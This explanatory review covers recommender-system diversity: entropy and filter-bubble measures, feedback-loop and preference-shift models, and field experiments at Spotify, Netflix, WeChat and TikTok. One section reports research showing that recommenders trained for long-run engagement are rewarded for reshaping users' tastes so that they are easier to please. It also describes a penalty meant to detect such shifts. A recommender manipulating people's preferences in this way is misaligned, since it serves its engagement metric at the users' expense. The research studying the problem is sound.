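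Both answers are valid, but each depends on an earlier choice. If the person who labelled the items had put all four sports under "sport", the entropy of the sports feed would be 0. Average distance also depends on how engineers trained the embeddings. An article for a new tax and an article against it use much the same words, so a model trained on text may place them close together. The measure would then show no more variety for a reader who sees both positions than for a reader who sees only one. A study of political variety therefore needs labels or embeddings that capture political position.

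Both formulas also measure only one list at a time, so a feed that repeated the same ten items every day would get the same score each day. Adding a few random items would usually improve the score.

### One person's range and everyone's

Individual diversity is the variety within one person's items, and aggregate diversity is the variety across all users' items together. One can rise while the other falls. Suppose a news site shows each of its four readers four articles. At first everyone gets the same front page, and then the site personalises it.

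| Reader | Shared front page | Personalised page |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Politics, sport, food, travel | 2 chess, 2 jazz |
| Ben | Politics, sport, food, travel | 2 gardening, 2 films |
| Carla | Politics, sport, food, travel | 2 politics, 2 history |
| Dev | Politics, sport, food, travel | 2 sport, 2 cars |
| Entropy for each reader | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Entropy of all 16 articles together | 2 bits | 3 bits |

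Personalisation halves the number of topics each reader sees, from four to two, and doubles the number the site shows in total, from four to eight. If the site went back to its shared front page, both changes would reverse. A recommender can also reduce the total range. *Challenging the Long Tail Recommendation* (2012) points out that some systems lead people to products that are new to them, but lead different people to the same ones.

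*Fairness and Diversity in Recommender Systems* (2023) explains that individual diversity matters for each user's satisfaction, while aggregate diversity matters for fairness to the people who supply the items. A jazz critic, for example, would welcome the personalised site because her work now has readers there. Over-personalisation concerns individual diversity, so a company cannot rule it out by reporting that its customers as a group now buy a wider range of products.

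Anwar and colleagues put both kinds of difference into one formula. They place every item's genre on a number line and define

filter bubble effect = variance of the users' averages ÷ average of the users' variances

The ratio's numerator measures how far apart people are, and its denominator measures how widely each person ranges. Suppose Ana reads items at 0 and 2, and Ben reads items at 6 and 8. Their averages, 1 and 7, have a variance of 9, and each person's items have a variance of 1, so the effect is 9 divided by 1, or 9. Now suppose a recommender moves both of them to the popular items at 3 and 5. Their averages become identical and the effect falls to 0, even though neither reads more widely than before. In the simulation, recommenders that learned from past consumption weakened the filter bubble largely by moving everyone towards popular items.

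### Four hard cases

Anwar and colleagues think the right levels of the filter bubble effect, entropy and distance depend on the case, and they do not recommend minimising or maximising any of them. The examples of four people illustrate why.

A chess enthusiast follows chess accounts, has watched almost nothing else for years and is happy with that. Someone recovering from a gambling addiction still follows several betting tipsters, but has asked the service to remove all betting content, and it has. A patient who used to see all sorts of health advice has asked for reliable medical sources only, and now sees content from hospitals and medical journals. A fourth person doesn't follow a local newspaper, has never clicked on local news and never sees any.

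| Is the feed narrower than... | a chronological feed? | an editor's selection? | the person's past range? | their choice on reflection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess enthusiast | No | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Recovering gambler | Yes | Probably | Yes | No |
| Patient | Yes | Depends on the editor | Yes | No |
| Reader without local news | No | Yes | No | Unknown |

The chess feed fails only the editor's standard, and it is hard to see who is worse off. Bruns notes that grouping with like-minded people is often beneficial, for example when it lets enthusiasts find one another across great distances. The feed may also be varied. If it divides evenly between openings, endgames, history and tournaments, its entropy is 2 bits using those four labels, but 0 if every video is simply labelled "chess". Even a contented enthusiast may be missing out, because they may never have seen videos about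 the board game Go that they would have loved. A service can easily test this by including one now and then. The enthusiast could also experience the other form of over-personalisation, for example if an assistant answered a question about tax returns with an analogy to a chess opening.

For the recovering gambler, less variety is the goal. If a feed has four items on football, four on music and two on betting, replacing the betting items with one more on football and one more on music lowers its entropy from 1.52 bits to 1. A researcher who used the person's past range of topics as the standard would record this as harm. A service that kept showing betting tips because of the person's history would score better on variety, but it would be over-personalising.

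A service has to remember a sensitive request in order to honour it, so the remedy is not simply to use less personal information. It also matters where the service uses that information. If someone is recovering from a gambling addiction, the service should use that fact to keep betting advertisements off their phone, but should not mention it in a message on the family television. Jiang and colleagues include addiction recovery among the events in their benchmark that an assistant should handle with care, and they test whether the assistant avoids raising such events unprompted.

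For the patient, more variety could be dangerous. A blog that sells miracle cures would raise the entropy of the sources and the average distance between articles. A good medical editor would leave it out, so an editor's selection is a better standard here than a chronological feed or the patient's past range. The patient's own choice on reflection is an incomplete standard, because someone can want reliable sources without being able to tell which ones they are. The patient therefore has to trust the service's judgement, and the service may begin to select what is comforting instead of what is reliable. If the patient stops reading whenever an article says that a treatment often fails, and the service responds by leaving such articles out, the feed is over-personalised even though every remaining source is sound.

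Two of the standards can't reveal that local news is missing, because the reader never followed or read any. Whether its absence counts as over-personalisation depends on what the reader would say if asked. Many people who never click on council news would still want to know that the nearest school is about to close. But if this reader knows exactly what is missing and doesn't care, the feed serves them well enough and is not over-personalised under the definition.

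The town may still suffer if few of its residents know what the council is doing, but the definition covers only harm to the person whose information the system uses. Pariser's point about Afghanistan is partly about this wider harm, because it depends on what citizens ought to know, whether or not they would miss it. The definition also applies only when personalisation causes the harm. If the local newspaper has closed, or the service has demoted news for everyone, the reader would see no local news however little the service knew about them.

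## How a recommender and its user can narrow each other over time

Once a service stops showing a reader a subject such as local news, it also stops collecting evidence about whether they would read it. Recommendations influence what people do, and engineers then train the system on that behaviour. This feedback loop can narrow a feed in two ways. A person's tastes may stay the same while the system fails to learn about them, or the recommendations may help change those tastes, which is called a preference shift.

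Most research on these loops uses mathematical models and simulations built on the researchers' assumptions about how people respond to what they see. The results depend on those assumptions, which researchers can check only by observing real people.

### When tastes stay fixed and the system stops learning

Suppose a viewer finishes 60% of the astronomy videos she sees and 50% of the cooking videos. A new service shows her ten of each in its first week. She finishes five of the cooking videos but, by chance, only four of the astronomy videos. About one in six viewers with her tastes would finish four or fewer of the astronomy videos.

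From then on, the service shows her 200 videos a week, all on the topic with the higher finishing rate so far. A second version of the service also explores, meaning it shows some items to learn about them. It fills 10% of its places at random, with ten videos on each topic. For simplicity, after the first week the viewer finishes exactly her usual share.

| Week | No exploration: cooking and astronomy shown | Estimated rate for astronomy | Videos finished | 10% exploration: cooking and astronomy shown | Estimated rate for astronomy | Videos finished |
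|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 and 10 | 40% | 9 | 10 and 10 | 40% | 9 |
| 2 | 200 and 0 | 40% | 100 | 190 and 10 | 50% | 101 |
| 3 | 200 and 0 | 40% | 100 | 190 and 10 | 53% | 101 |
| 4 | 200 and 0 | 40% | 100 | 10 and 190 | 59% | 119 |
| 5 | 200 and 0 | 40% | 100 | 10 and 190 | 60% | 119 |

Without exploration, the service never corrects its mistake, because she finishes half the cooking videos every week, just as it predicts. With exploration, the estimated finish rate for astronomy matches the rate for cooking after the second week and exceeds it after the third. If the trial had been right and she finished only 40% of astronomy videos, she would have finished one fewer video a week because of exploration.

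Random exploration works less well when there are many topics. With 200 topics, those 20 random places would give astronomy one video every ten weeks. At that rate, showing the 20 extra videos that corrected the estimate would take almost four years, so a large service has to choose carefully what to try.

Well-chosen exploration need not reduce engagement. *When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?* (Tuzhilin, 2026) describes a recommender that favours items likely to make a person curious. In a large experiment with real viewers on a video-streaming service in Asia, it increased clicks, views and time spent compared with the existing system. These measures cannot show whether anyone's interests became broader.

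The viewer may also stop learning about her own tastes. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models a consumer who has to try things to find out what she values. In this theory, some patterns of consumption reveal her preferences, while others preserve a mistaken belief or prevent her from learning at all. A provider can speed up or slow down her learning by changing which combinations of goods it offers.

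Users contribute to the narrowing too. In an experiment reported in *Algorithms vs. Peers* (2025), users in every group were more likely to click on articles that repeated what they had already seen. A system that bases its recommendations on clicks will therefore tend to become repetitive, even if it estimates everyone's tastes correctly.

### When exposure changes tastes

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, model a person whose tastes move towards things they like and away from things they dislike. Tastes and items are both embeddings of length 1. After the person consumes an item,

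new tastes = p + η × (p · q) × q, rescaled to length 1

Here p represents the person's tastes, q represents the item, and the dot product p · q is how much the person likes the item. The number η sets how strongly people respond to what they consume.

Suppose the astronomy fan starts at (0.6, 0.8), where the first number is her liking for cooking and the second is her liking for astronomy. A cooking video is at (1, 0), and η is 0.1. One cooking video moves her to (0.66, 0.8), which rescales to (0.64, 0.77).

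| Cooking videos watched | Liking for cooking | Liking for astronomy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.19 |
| 30 | 1.00 | 0.08 |

After four videos she prefers cooking, so the service's mistaken estimate has become correct. If the service began exploring a week later, her responses would confirm that preference and its recommendations would stay the same.

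Dean and Morgenstern prove that when a system keeps repeating one item, a person's tastes converge on it as long as they initially like it at all. High ratings are therefore almost trivially easy to achieve in this model. If the system gives each person the available item closest to their tastes, people with slightly different tastes all converge on the same point, which Dean and Morgenstern call "mode collapse".

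To avoid this, Dean and Morgenstern aim instead to keep people's tastes close to where they started. Repeatedly recommending the item closest to someone's tastes fails, because even a small difference pulls their tastes towards that item. Choosing at random among suitable items can succeed. If someone's tastes lie midway between two fairly similar films, showing each half the time makes the two pulls cancel out. The proof assumes that the catalogue is rich enough and that people become less sensitive to recommendations over time.

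This result depends largely on the model's assumptions. The viewer's liking for astronomy falls, although she has seen none, only because the formula rescales her tastes to a fixed length. Real people can take up cooking and still love astronomy. Dean and Morgenstern also point out that boredom has the opposite effect, pushing people away from whatever they have seen too often.

### When a loop runs away

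In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) examine the conditions under which a person's interest in an item grows or shrinks without limit. They represent this interest as a number and prove two theorems about items that a system keeps showing forever.

The weaker theorem concerns interest that eventually passes any limit but may come back. It assumes there is a level above which interest always has some chance of rising and below which it always has some chance of falling. An interest that rose or fell on a coin toss would meet this condition, so we can learn little about recommenders from the theorem.

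The stronger theorem, about interest that goes to an extreme and stays there, adds two conditions. No single step can exceed some fixed size, and once interest is far enough from zero, the average step must push it further away by at least a fixed amount, which describes a self-reinforcing loop.

Jiang and colleagues then simulated a person choosing from 100 items, shown five at a time. The chance of a click is 50% when the person's interest in an item is 0 and 88% when it is 2. For about half the items, a click raises interest by a small step and passing the item over lowers it by the same step. When interest in one of these items is 2, it therefore grows by an average of 76% of a step each time the item is shown. For the other items, a click lowers interest and passing the item over raises it.

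Under every method except random selection, the feed and the person's strongest interests soon narrowed to the five most strongly reinforced items. A system given the person's exact interests caused faster change than two standard methods that had to learn them by trial and error. Adding a little random noise to that system sped up the change further, because chance selections uncovered items with even stronger reinforcement. Larger amounts of noise slowed the change.

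Exploration is therefore a weaker remedy here than in the astronomy example. It can correct a wrong estimate, but if every showing of an item may strengthen an interest, it also gives the loop more interests to amplify. Even a completely random feed eventually drove interests to extremes when the set of items was fixed. Combining continual exploration with a steadily growing supply of new items worked best, because new items let a system limit how often it shows any one item. For the system that knew every interest exactly, new items slowed the change, but interests still went to extremes.

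### Why training for long-run engagement could change people

A recommender that chooses whichever item will do best now can change a user's tastes by accident. Training it to maximise engagement over months rewards it for changing those tastes in ways that make the user easier to please.

Suppose someone with mixed tastes engages with 60% of recommendations, but would engage with 90% if they had one strong, predictable interest. Creating that interest takes ten recommendations, and the person engages with only half of them. A system that maximises engagement with each recommendation separately would not do this, because 50% is less than 60%. Over 100 recommendations, however, creating the interest brings 5 + 81 = 86 engagements instead of 60. Training that rewards total engagement would favour this strategy even if nobody at the company intended it.

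In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose a way to detect such effects before a company launches a recommender. They train a neural network on records of what people saw and chose. The network estimates each person's tastes at the next step, and an assumed rule converts those tastes into predicted choices. Training adjusts the estimates until the predicted choices match the real ones.

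The network can then simulate a user. It chooses from a list the new recommender provides, and each choice is added to the history used for the next estimate. Repeating this many times shows how the recommender would probably change people's tastes.

To judge whether the change is acceptable, the method compares it with two reference points. One is the person's original tastes. The other is how their tastes would have developed with random recommendations, which the paper calls "natural" preference shifts. Training then maximises

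engagement + value of the same items under original tastes + value of the same items under "natural" tastes

A recommender scores badly on the last two terms if people enjoy its recommendations only because it has changed them. Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated people whose choices were more predictable for some tastes than for others.

| Simulated recommender | Engagement | Value under original tastes | Value under "natural" tastes |
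|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Trained on long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Trained on long-run engagement, with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Training for long-run engagement produced the most engagement, but the recommended items had no value under users' original preferences. The penalty largely fixed this, while lowering engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues describe that loss as slight, but it is about 30%, which a company would probably notice.

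In practice, a company would have to train the recommender on the network's simulated choices, without knowing how people's tastes really change. This worked almost as well in the experiment, with a total score of 15.52 against 16.05. However, the researchers built a setting in which changing people's tastes would be rewarded, so the results do not show how often real systems do it. The reference points are also debatable. Random recommendations can change tastes too, and penalising every departure from the reference points would discourage a service from helping someone develop a worthwhile new interest.

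### Accurate recommendations that leave people bored

Samsun Knight, an economist at the University of Toronto, gives new interests a central role in a model published in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* in 2026. He explains it in an article for cultural economists, *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*. Enjoyment in the model follows an inverted U, rising as people get to know a style and falling as they tire of it.

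Suppose a listener gets 2 units of enjoyment from each of her first three songs in a new style and 8 from each later one. Her old favourite also used to give her 8, but now gives her 4 because she has heard it so often.

| Length of test (invented numbers) | Enjoyment from the overplayed favourite | Enjoyment from the new style |
|---|---|---|
| 3 songs | 12 | 6 |
| 8 songs | 32 | 46 |

A platform that stops the test after three songs will reject the new style. Knight calls this myopia. It affects even a platform that understands how familiarity works, because companies usually run tests for weeks or months, while tastes can take years to develop. His main example is hip-hop, which many listeners disliked at first. He argues that a modern recommender tested on disco and funk fans in 1978 might have stopped promoting hip-hop.

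A platform can also treat familiarity as quality. If it takes the scores of 4 and 2 as fixed facts about the two styles, it will keep playing the favourite, which will keep scoring 4, so its predictions can be almost perfect even when the listener is bored. Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium because the platform's choices produce the evidence that seems to justify them.

Dolan (2026) reports in *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* that Knight proves such a platform eventually stops exploring. It may also alternate between a good item that people are tired of and a mediocre one, without discovering that people would enjoy the good one again after a break from it.

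Knight checked the mathematics with 1,000 simulated trials. Moderate errors in prediction improved people's long-run enjoyment by giving them a break from their favourites and exposing them to unfamiliar styles, while large errors reduced it. Salvador (2026) points out in *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored* that a platform could introduce variety deliberately instead of relying on mistakes. The model uses no data from subscribers and does not show that Spotify or any other service has made its listeners bored.

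A little noise speeds up the loop in the 2019 simulation by Jiang and colleagues but helps people in Knight's model. The results differ because the simulation narrows a feed to items whose appeal grows with every click, whereas people in Knight's model eventually tire of every style. For music, boredom seems the more realistic assumption. *Discovery Dynamics* (2022) describes research on repeat consumption in several areas, including radio playlists, which led to a model in which people return to something new for a while, tire of it and drop it.

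The two models agree more closely about large catalogues, which help only if the system explores them. Knight finds that a larger catalogue makes the problem worse, because a platform can rotate among familiar items while good unfamiliar ones stay hidden. In the 2019 simulation, a larger catalogue slowed the loop for methods that kept exploring but sped it up for the system that knew every interest exactly.

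### What happened in two years of simulated shopping and listening

Some studies have found that recommenders widen the range of things each person consumes but narrow the range consumed across all users. Researchers call this the diversity paradox. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) tested it with a simulation based on records from 1,021 Amazon shoppers and 366 users of the music service Last.fm.

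The researchers trained eight recommenders on real records and then simulated two years of choices, retraining each recommender every month. At each choice, the simulated person picked from a list of 20 recommendations with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, which was set to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100%. Otherwise the person chose from a set of 40% generally popular items, 40% items they had often chosen before and 20% items new to them.

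The study measures variety with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when someone has consumed all their items equally often and approaches 1 when a few items dominate. At the end of the two years, people who followed more recommendations generally had more even consumption, especially on Last.fm. But total sales on Amazon became more concentrated. With one recommender, the Gini coefficient for all shoppers together rose from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everyone always did. Overall concentration on Last.fm changed little.

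Over time, however, individual variety fell in every condition. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the widening is an illusion and that the feedback loop gradually narrows what people consume. But variety also fell when the adoption rate was zero, meaning nobody followed a recommendation, so the recommender cannot be the only cause. The simulated people tended to repeat themselves even without recommendations, because 40% of the items they considered were past favourites.

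Some of the fall in variety may come from the measure itself, which covers a person's whole history. Suppose that every week someone buys coffee and one item they have never bought before. After one week they have bought two items once each, and the Gini coefficient is 0. After ten weeks they have bought coffee ten times and ten other items once each, and the coefficient is 0.41. By this measure their variety has fallen, although their habits are the same and they have bought nine more kinds of item.

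The measure can also overstate variety. On Last.fm, one recommender spread people's plays more evenly across artists they already knew, without leading them to new ones.

The finding about total sales is also specific to these recommenders and datasets. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports an experiment with 8.5 million Netflix users, in which better recommendations moved viewing from a few hugely popular titles towards moderately popular ones. Because the experiment observed real viewers, it is stronger evidence about Netflix than a simulation of other services could be.

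### Whether joining data sources breaks the loop

Records from outside a feed can reveal interests that the feed has stopped testing. If the astronomy fan searches for telescopes, a service that can use her searches may correct its mistake the same day, without years of random exploration. A small experiment with real people by Wang and colleagues offers some support, since records from other services helped an AI agent find new interests, but it did not follow a feedback loop over time.

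Outside evidence only helps if it is independent of the feed. If someone searches for a recipe they just saw in a recommended video, the search repeats what the feed already suggested. Joining services can also make their evidence less independent.

Suppose a video app wrongly infers that someone prefers medicine to astronomy. The person clicks on 10% of items about medicine and 20% of those about astronomy. The app shows them 90 items about medicine and 10 about astronomy. A shop and a news app have no estimate of this preference yet, so they would each show 50 items on each topic.

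| Clicks on medicine and astronomy (invented numbers) | Video app | Shop | News app | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each service chooses separately, then they join their records | 9 and 2 | 5 and 10 | 5 and 10 | 19 and 22 |
| All three use the video app's profile from the start | 9 and 2 | 9 and 2 | 9 and 2 | 27 and 6 |

In the first row, the combined records correct the mistake. In the second, the mistake spreads to all three services, and the combined records seem to confirm it because they contain three times as many clicks. Dividing clicks by the number of items shown could still reveal the mistake, since it gives 10% for medicine and 20% for astronomy. A profile that only counts clicks would not show this difference. Keeping some exploration separate in each service would also preserve independent evidence.

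None of these models includes several services that share a user model. The nearest evidence comes from the simulation by Barlacchi and colleagues, where two of the eight recommenders also used information about people and items, such as age and product category. These two did not predict better than the others overall, and individual variety also fell when they were used. However, someone's age is a fixed fact, so it can't reveal a new interest the way a search can.

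More data is also less useful for preventing shifts in a user's preferences than for correcting a recommender's mistakes about them. If months of cooking videos have turned an astronomy fan into a cooking fan, her searches and purchases will reflect the change too. Older records might show what she used to like, but they cannot show whether she is glad to have changed.

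## Evidence on the range of what people watch, hear and buy

Experiments on real people are better evidence than simulations, but few companies have published any that measure variety. The published results conflict, partly because the experiments compared personalisation with different alternatives.

### Podcasts and shopping

In April 2019, Spotify showed a row of ten suggestions called "Podcasts to Try" to 852,937 subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on Spotify. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) describes how a neural network chose the podcasts for one group using each person's music history and demographic details. Each person in the other group got the ten most popular podcasts among people of their gender, age group and country.

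Over two weeks, the personalised group played 28.9% more podcasts than the control group. Among people who played any, personalisation lowered entropy across Spotify's 13 podcast categories by 11.5%, equivalent to a fall from about 1.9 equally common categories to about 1.7. Listeners' choices also became less alike, which raised aggregate diversity by 6%.

Personalisation also led 36% more people to try a podcast, and these extra listeners may have had different habits, which could have affected the 11.5% fall. Holtz and colleagues therefore made a separate estimate for people who would have played a podcast with or without personalisation, and found a fall of almost the same size. When everyone in the experiment is counted, entropy rises by 21%, but only because people who played nothing score zero and the personalised group had fewer of them. Part of the fall may also come from how podcasts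 are labelled. A podcast with four category tags counts towards four categories, so playing podcasts with fewer tags lowers the score.

The suggestions seem to have affected what people looked for on their own. In parts of the app that the experiment did not change, such as search, entropy was 3.3% lower in the personalised group. But Holtz and colleagues report that the effects shrank quickly after the two-week experiment ended, and some disappeared, so there was little sign of a lasting shift in preferences.

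Lee and Hosanagar (2019), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, report nearly the reverse pattern from an experiment with 1,138,238 users and 82,290 products at a large North American retailer. Some shoppers saw no recommendations, while others saw products that people with similar histories had viewed or bought. Recommendations concentrated total sales on fewer products, and those based on purchases did so more than those based on views.

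Individual shoppers did not buy a narrower range of products, and some bought a wider one. Lee and Hosanagar found that recommendations led people to kinds of product they had not bought before, but led similar people to the same ones. Niche products sold more copies but lost market share because sales of other products grew faster. In a hypothetical example, if a niche product's sales rise from 10 to 12 while a bestseller's rise from 100 to 150, the niche product's share of their combined sales falls from 9.1% to 7.4%.

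Another retail experiment compared personalised rankings with a single bestseller list. Morozov, Donnelly and Kanodia (2023) found that personalisation made shoppers search and buy more. They also estimated that it left shoppers better off, even though the retailer's algorithm gave some weight to profit.

### Newer experiments on streaming, articles and short video

Netflix periodically keeps a small share of its subscribers on an old version of its recommender to measure progress. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, by researchers who all worked at Netflix, covers a 60-day test of this kind that began in February 2025. One group kept the old version, and the other received every update.

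The researchers measured concentration by squaring each title's share of recommendations or plays and adding up the results, which gives a lower figure when these are spread over more titles. The updates lowered this figure by 5.7% for recommendations and by 1.2% for plays. Subscribers with the updated version played 0.62% more in total and 1.2% more distinct titles. The proposed explanation is that a recommender with weak evidence about a title's audience recommends hits instead, and does so less often as it gets better at using the evidence.

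A rise in distinct titles is only modest evidence of broader viewing, because a sixth crime documentary counts as much as a first comedy. Both groups had personalised recommendations, so the test cannot measure the effect of personalisation itself. To estimate that effect in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) built a statistical model of how two million American subscribers chose among about 7,000 titles, then simulated replacing Netflix's recommender with simpler ones.

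| Replacement | Chance of watching anything | Concentration (squared shares) | Concentration (Gini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% | −0.7% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% | −0.1% |
| Basic matrix factorisation | −4% | +37.5% | +1.1% |

Netflix's recommender spreads viewing much more widely than a list of hits would, but slightly less widely than random titles would. Switching to a list of hits raises one measure of concentration by 42.5% but leaves the other almost unchanged. The first measure squares each title's share of viewing, which gives the biggest titles far more weight.

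These figures are estimates, but the model's predictions correlated well (0.86) with the shifts in viewing measured in a real experiment that promoted some kinds of title over others. The matrix factorisation was a basic, untuned version, so it may make Netflix's older systems look worse than they were. The figures also describe all viewers together, so each person could still be watching a narrow range.

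The variety of what people saw and the variety of what they chose moved in opposite directions on the Chinese social app WeChat. *Algorithms vs. Peers* reports a two-week experiment with 2.1 million users of an article channel on the app. One group got articles chosen by an algorithm, and the others got articles their contacts had shared. Each article had one of 60 topics, and it counted as new to a person if they had not clicked on anything on that topic in the previous month.

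Articles from contacts were about 1.3% more likely to be on a new topic than articles from the algorithm. But among the articles people clicked on, new topics were 2.8% more common in articles from the algorithm than in unendorsed articles from contacts, probably because the algorithm was better at guessing which unfamiliar topics a person would enjoy. The true differences may be larger, because WeChat switched to the algorithm whenever contacts' articles ran out. However, people had clicked on an average of only 12.5 articles in the previous month, so some "new" topics were probably old interests.

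An experiment on a short-video platform revealed an interest that the recommender had apparently missed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a campaign meant to get people to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform made a randomly chosen group of users more likely to see videos in which celebrities told them to rest. Their late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign week and their overall use by 2.18%, and the increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended.

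Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had shown some people too few celebrity videos to learn that they liked them, and that the campaign supplied the missing evidence, which led the recommender to show them more. This is a real counterpart to the astronomy fan whose service stopped testing her interest, although the evidence for the explanation is indirect and comes from the platform's logs. The main results measure how much people used the platform, not the variety of what they watched, and people who stayed up later because of a sleep campaign may not welcome the additional viewing.

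Turning personalisation off for randomly chosen users would test more directly whether short-video apps narrow what people watch. Researchers have done this at least twice, but to study other questions. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) describes an experiment with 8 million users of an Indian platform similar to TikTok. The experiment replaced personalised feeds with random content to study how people interact with toxic posts. SIPS's *Lessons Learned from a Field Experiment on TikTok's Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) describes a study of 700 TikTok users, some of whom turned personalisation off for two weeks. Its listed outcomes are mental health, political polarisation and problematic use.

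### What people's own histories show

Earlier studies mostly compared people who relied on recommendations with people who didn't. Nguyen and colleagues did this in 2014 with users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site. The films the site recommended became slightly less varied over time, but the range of films people watched narrowed less among those who followed the recommendations than among those who ignored them.

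Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) studied listening on Spotify, and their results seem to suggest the opposite. According to Holtz and colleagues' summary, people listened more widely when they chose the music themselves than when the algorithm chose it. Those whose listening became more varied over time had moved away from algorithmic recommendations.

Self-selection could produce both results even if recommendations had no effect. Suppose a service has 100 curious users, who each explore eight genres whatever it recommends, and 100 settled users, who each stick to four.

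| Who follows recommendations (invented numbers) | Average genres, followers | Average genres, others |
|---|---|---|
| 80 curious users and 20 settled users | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| 20 curious users and 80 settled users | 4.8 | 7.2 |

The first row could describe a film site where curious people seek suggestions. The second could describe a music app where people with settled tastes let the algorithm choose songs while curious people search. Changes over time have the same weakness, since someone who makes new friends may start searching for those friends' favourite bands and stop using the automatic playlists. Anderson and colleagues also found that people with varied tastes were less likely to leave Spotify and more likely to start paying for it. Variety may have kept them there, but keen music fans might both listen widely and pay anyway.

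Newer studies of people's histories are more detailed but have no better comparison group. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (Masood, Kannan and colleagues, 2025) analysed TikTok histories from 100 people, using an AI model to sort 2.65 million videos into 100 topics. On a single day, a person's top five topics took up about half of their viewing time, although TikTok showed them videos on about 52 topics. Over roughly six months, the top five took up 22%.

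The two figures differ because people's favourite topics changed from day to day. In an extreme case, someone who watches a different topic each day of the week spends 100% of each day's viewing time on one topic but only 14% of the week's viewing time on any one topic. Masood and colleagues cannot tell whether TikTok rotated the topics or people's moods changed. Nearly all their participants were under 35, and the data predate TikTok's acquisition by a US entity.

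How much people watch can also distort the results. *A Large-scale Dataset with Behavior, Attributes, and Content of Mobile Short-video Platform* (2025) tracked how many categories people covered over seven days, relative to the median user. People who watched at least three videos a day held steady against the median, while those who watched fewer fell further behind it. The lighter viewers may have watched too little to cover many categories.

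### Tests with automated accounts

Researchers can also run accounts that follow a fixed script, which avoids self-selection but doesn't show how real people behave. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), scripted accounts on TikTok searched for a topic and watched 25 videos about it. They then scrolled through 200 videos in the main feed, watching everything on the topic and skipping everything else. For fitness, 76 of the 200 videos (38%) were on the topic. Personalisation was fast, but 62% of the feed was still about other things, even though the account skipped those videos.

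Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) made their accounts more lifelike by training AI agents on the recorded behaviour of two real people (*PersonaAct*). The agents used new accounts on the Chinese video site Bilibili. After 800 interactions, the number of categories in each run of 50 videos had fallen by 20% for one agent and 40% for the other. A new account starts with a broad feed because the site has no data about it, so any working recommender would produce some decline.

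Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the narrowing could be undone. They took an account that had adapted to one agent and reversed the agent's habits, so that it watched longest what it would previously have skipped. Comedy fell from 17.5% of the feed to 6.25%, and two music categories from outside the top ten rose to first and second place, but several of the old categories remained.

Findings from audits of recommender systems date quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier tests and found that the variety of recommended videos had risen significantly in three years. Its subtitle refers to the "short-term validity" of such findings.

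### Why the results differ

| Experiment | What the comparison group got | One person's range | All users' range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz and colleagues | Podcasts popular with similar people | Fewer categories | Wider |
| Lee and Hosanagar | No recommendations | Similar or wider | Narrower |
| *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* | An older version of the recommender | More titles | Wider |
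| *Algorithms vs. Peers* | Articles that contacts had shared | Fewer new topics shown, more clicked on | – |

Much of the disagreement about the range across all users comes from differences in what the comparison groups saw. Spotify's comparison group saw lists of hits, which concentrate listening by design, so almost any personal selection would have spread listening out. The retailer's comparison group saw no recommendations. The retailer also used traditional collaborative filtering, which favours products with long records of views or purchases. The Netflix model fits this explanation, since basic matrix factorisation, another form of collaborative filtering, concentrated viewing far more than random titles did.

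Holtz and colleagues suggest that part of the difference comes from counting categories instead of products. That choice cannot explain the result for all users, because listening on Spotify also became less concentrated when they counted individual podcasts. Among the top 1,000 podcasts, the Gini coefficient fell from 0.69 to 0.64.

The unit counted matters more when measuring one person's range. A listener who goes from one comedy podcast and one news podcast to four true crime podcasts hears twice as many podcasts but half as many categories. A study would report that this person's range had widened if it counted podcasts, but narrowed if it counted categories.

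The length of a study determines which effects it can detect. Spotify's two-week experiment could not test a feedback loop, because Spotify did not update its suggestions during that time and removed them as soon as someone played a podcast. Netflix's test lasted 60 days, and its effects on engagement held steady or grew. But if both versions of the recommender had narrowed people's viewing by 10% over that time, the comparison would have shown no difference, so such a test would miss a shared decline like the one in the simulation by Barlacchi and colleagues.

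There is therefore some evidence that personalisation narrows an individual's choices, but it is limited. The best example comes from people who had never played a podcast on Spotify. Over two weeks, those given personalised suggestions played about 11.5% less variety in podcast categories than those given a list of hits, though even they listened to a wider range than they had before. None of these experiments shows whether years of personalisation make people's habits narrower than they would otherwise be.

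### Whether adding data sources changes the range

None of these studies isolates the effect of extra data on variety. The Spotify experiment comes close because it used music history to recommend podcasts. But the comparison group lacked both the music data and individual recommendations, so either could have caused the difference. Lee and Hosanagar compared two signals, views and purchases, but replaced one with the other instead of combining them. Netflix's updates mainly extracted more information from data the company already had.

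Korganbekova's *Balancing User Privacy and Personalization* examines what happens when a recommender has less data. It starts with a field experiment on personalised rankings at the furniture retailer Wayfair, then retrains the ranking algorithm as if privacy rules had limited tracking, and uses a model of how people search to estimate the consequences. This isolates the effect of the data better than the other studies do, but the results are estimates from a model, and shoppers were not randomly assigned to the restricted version.

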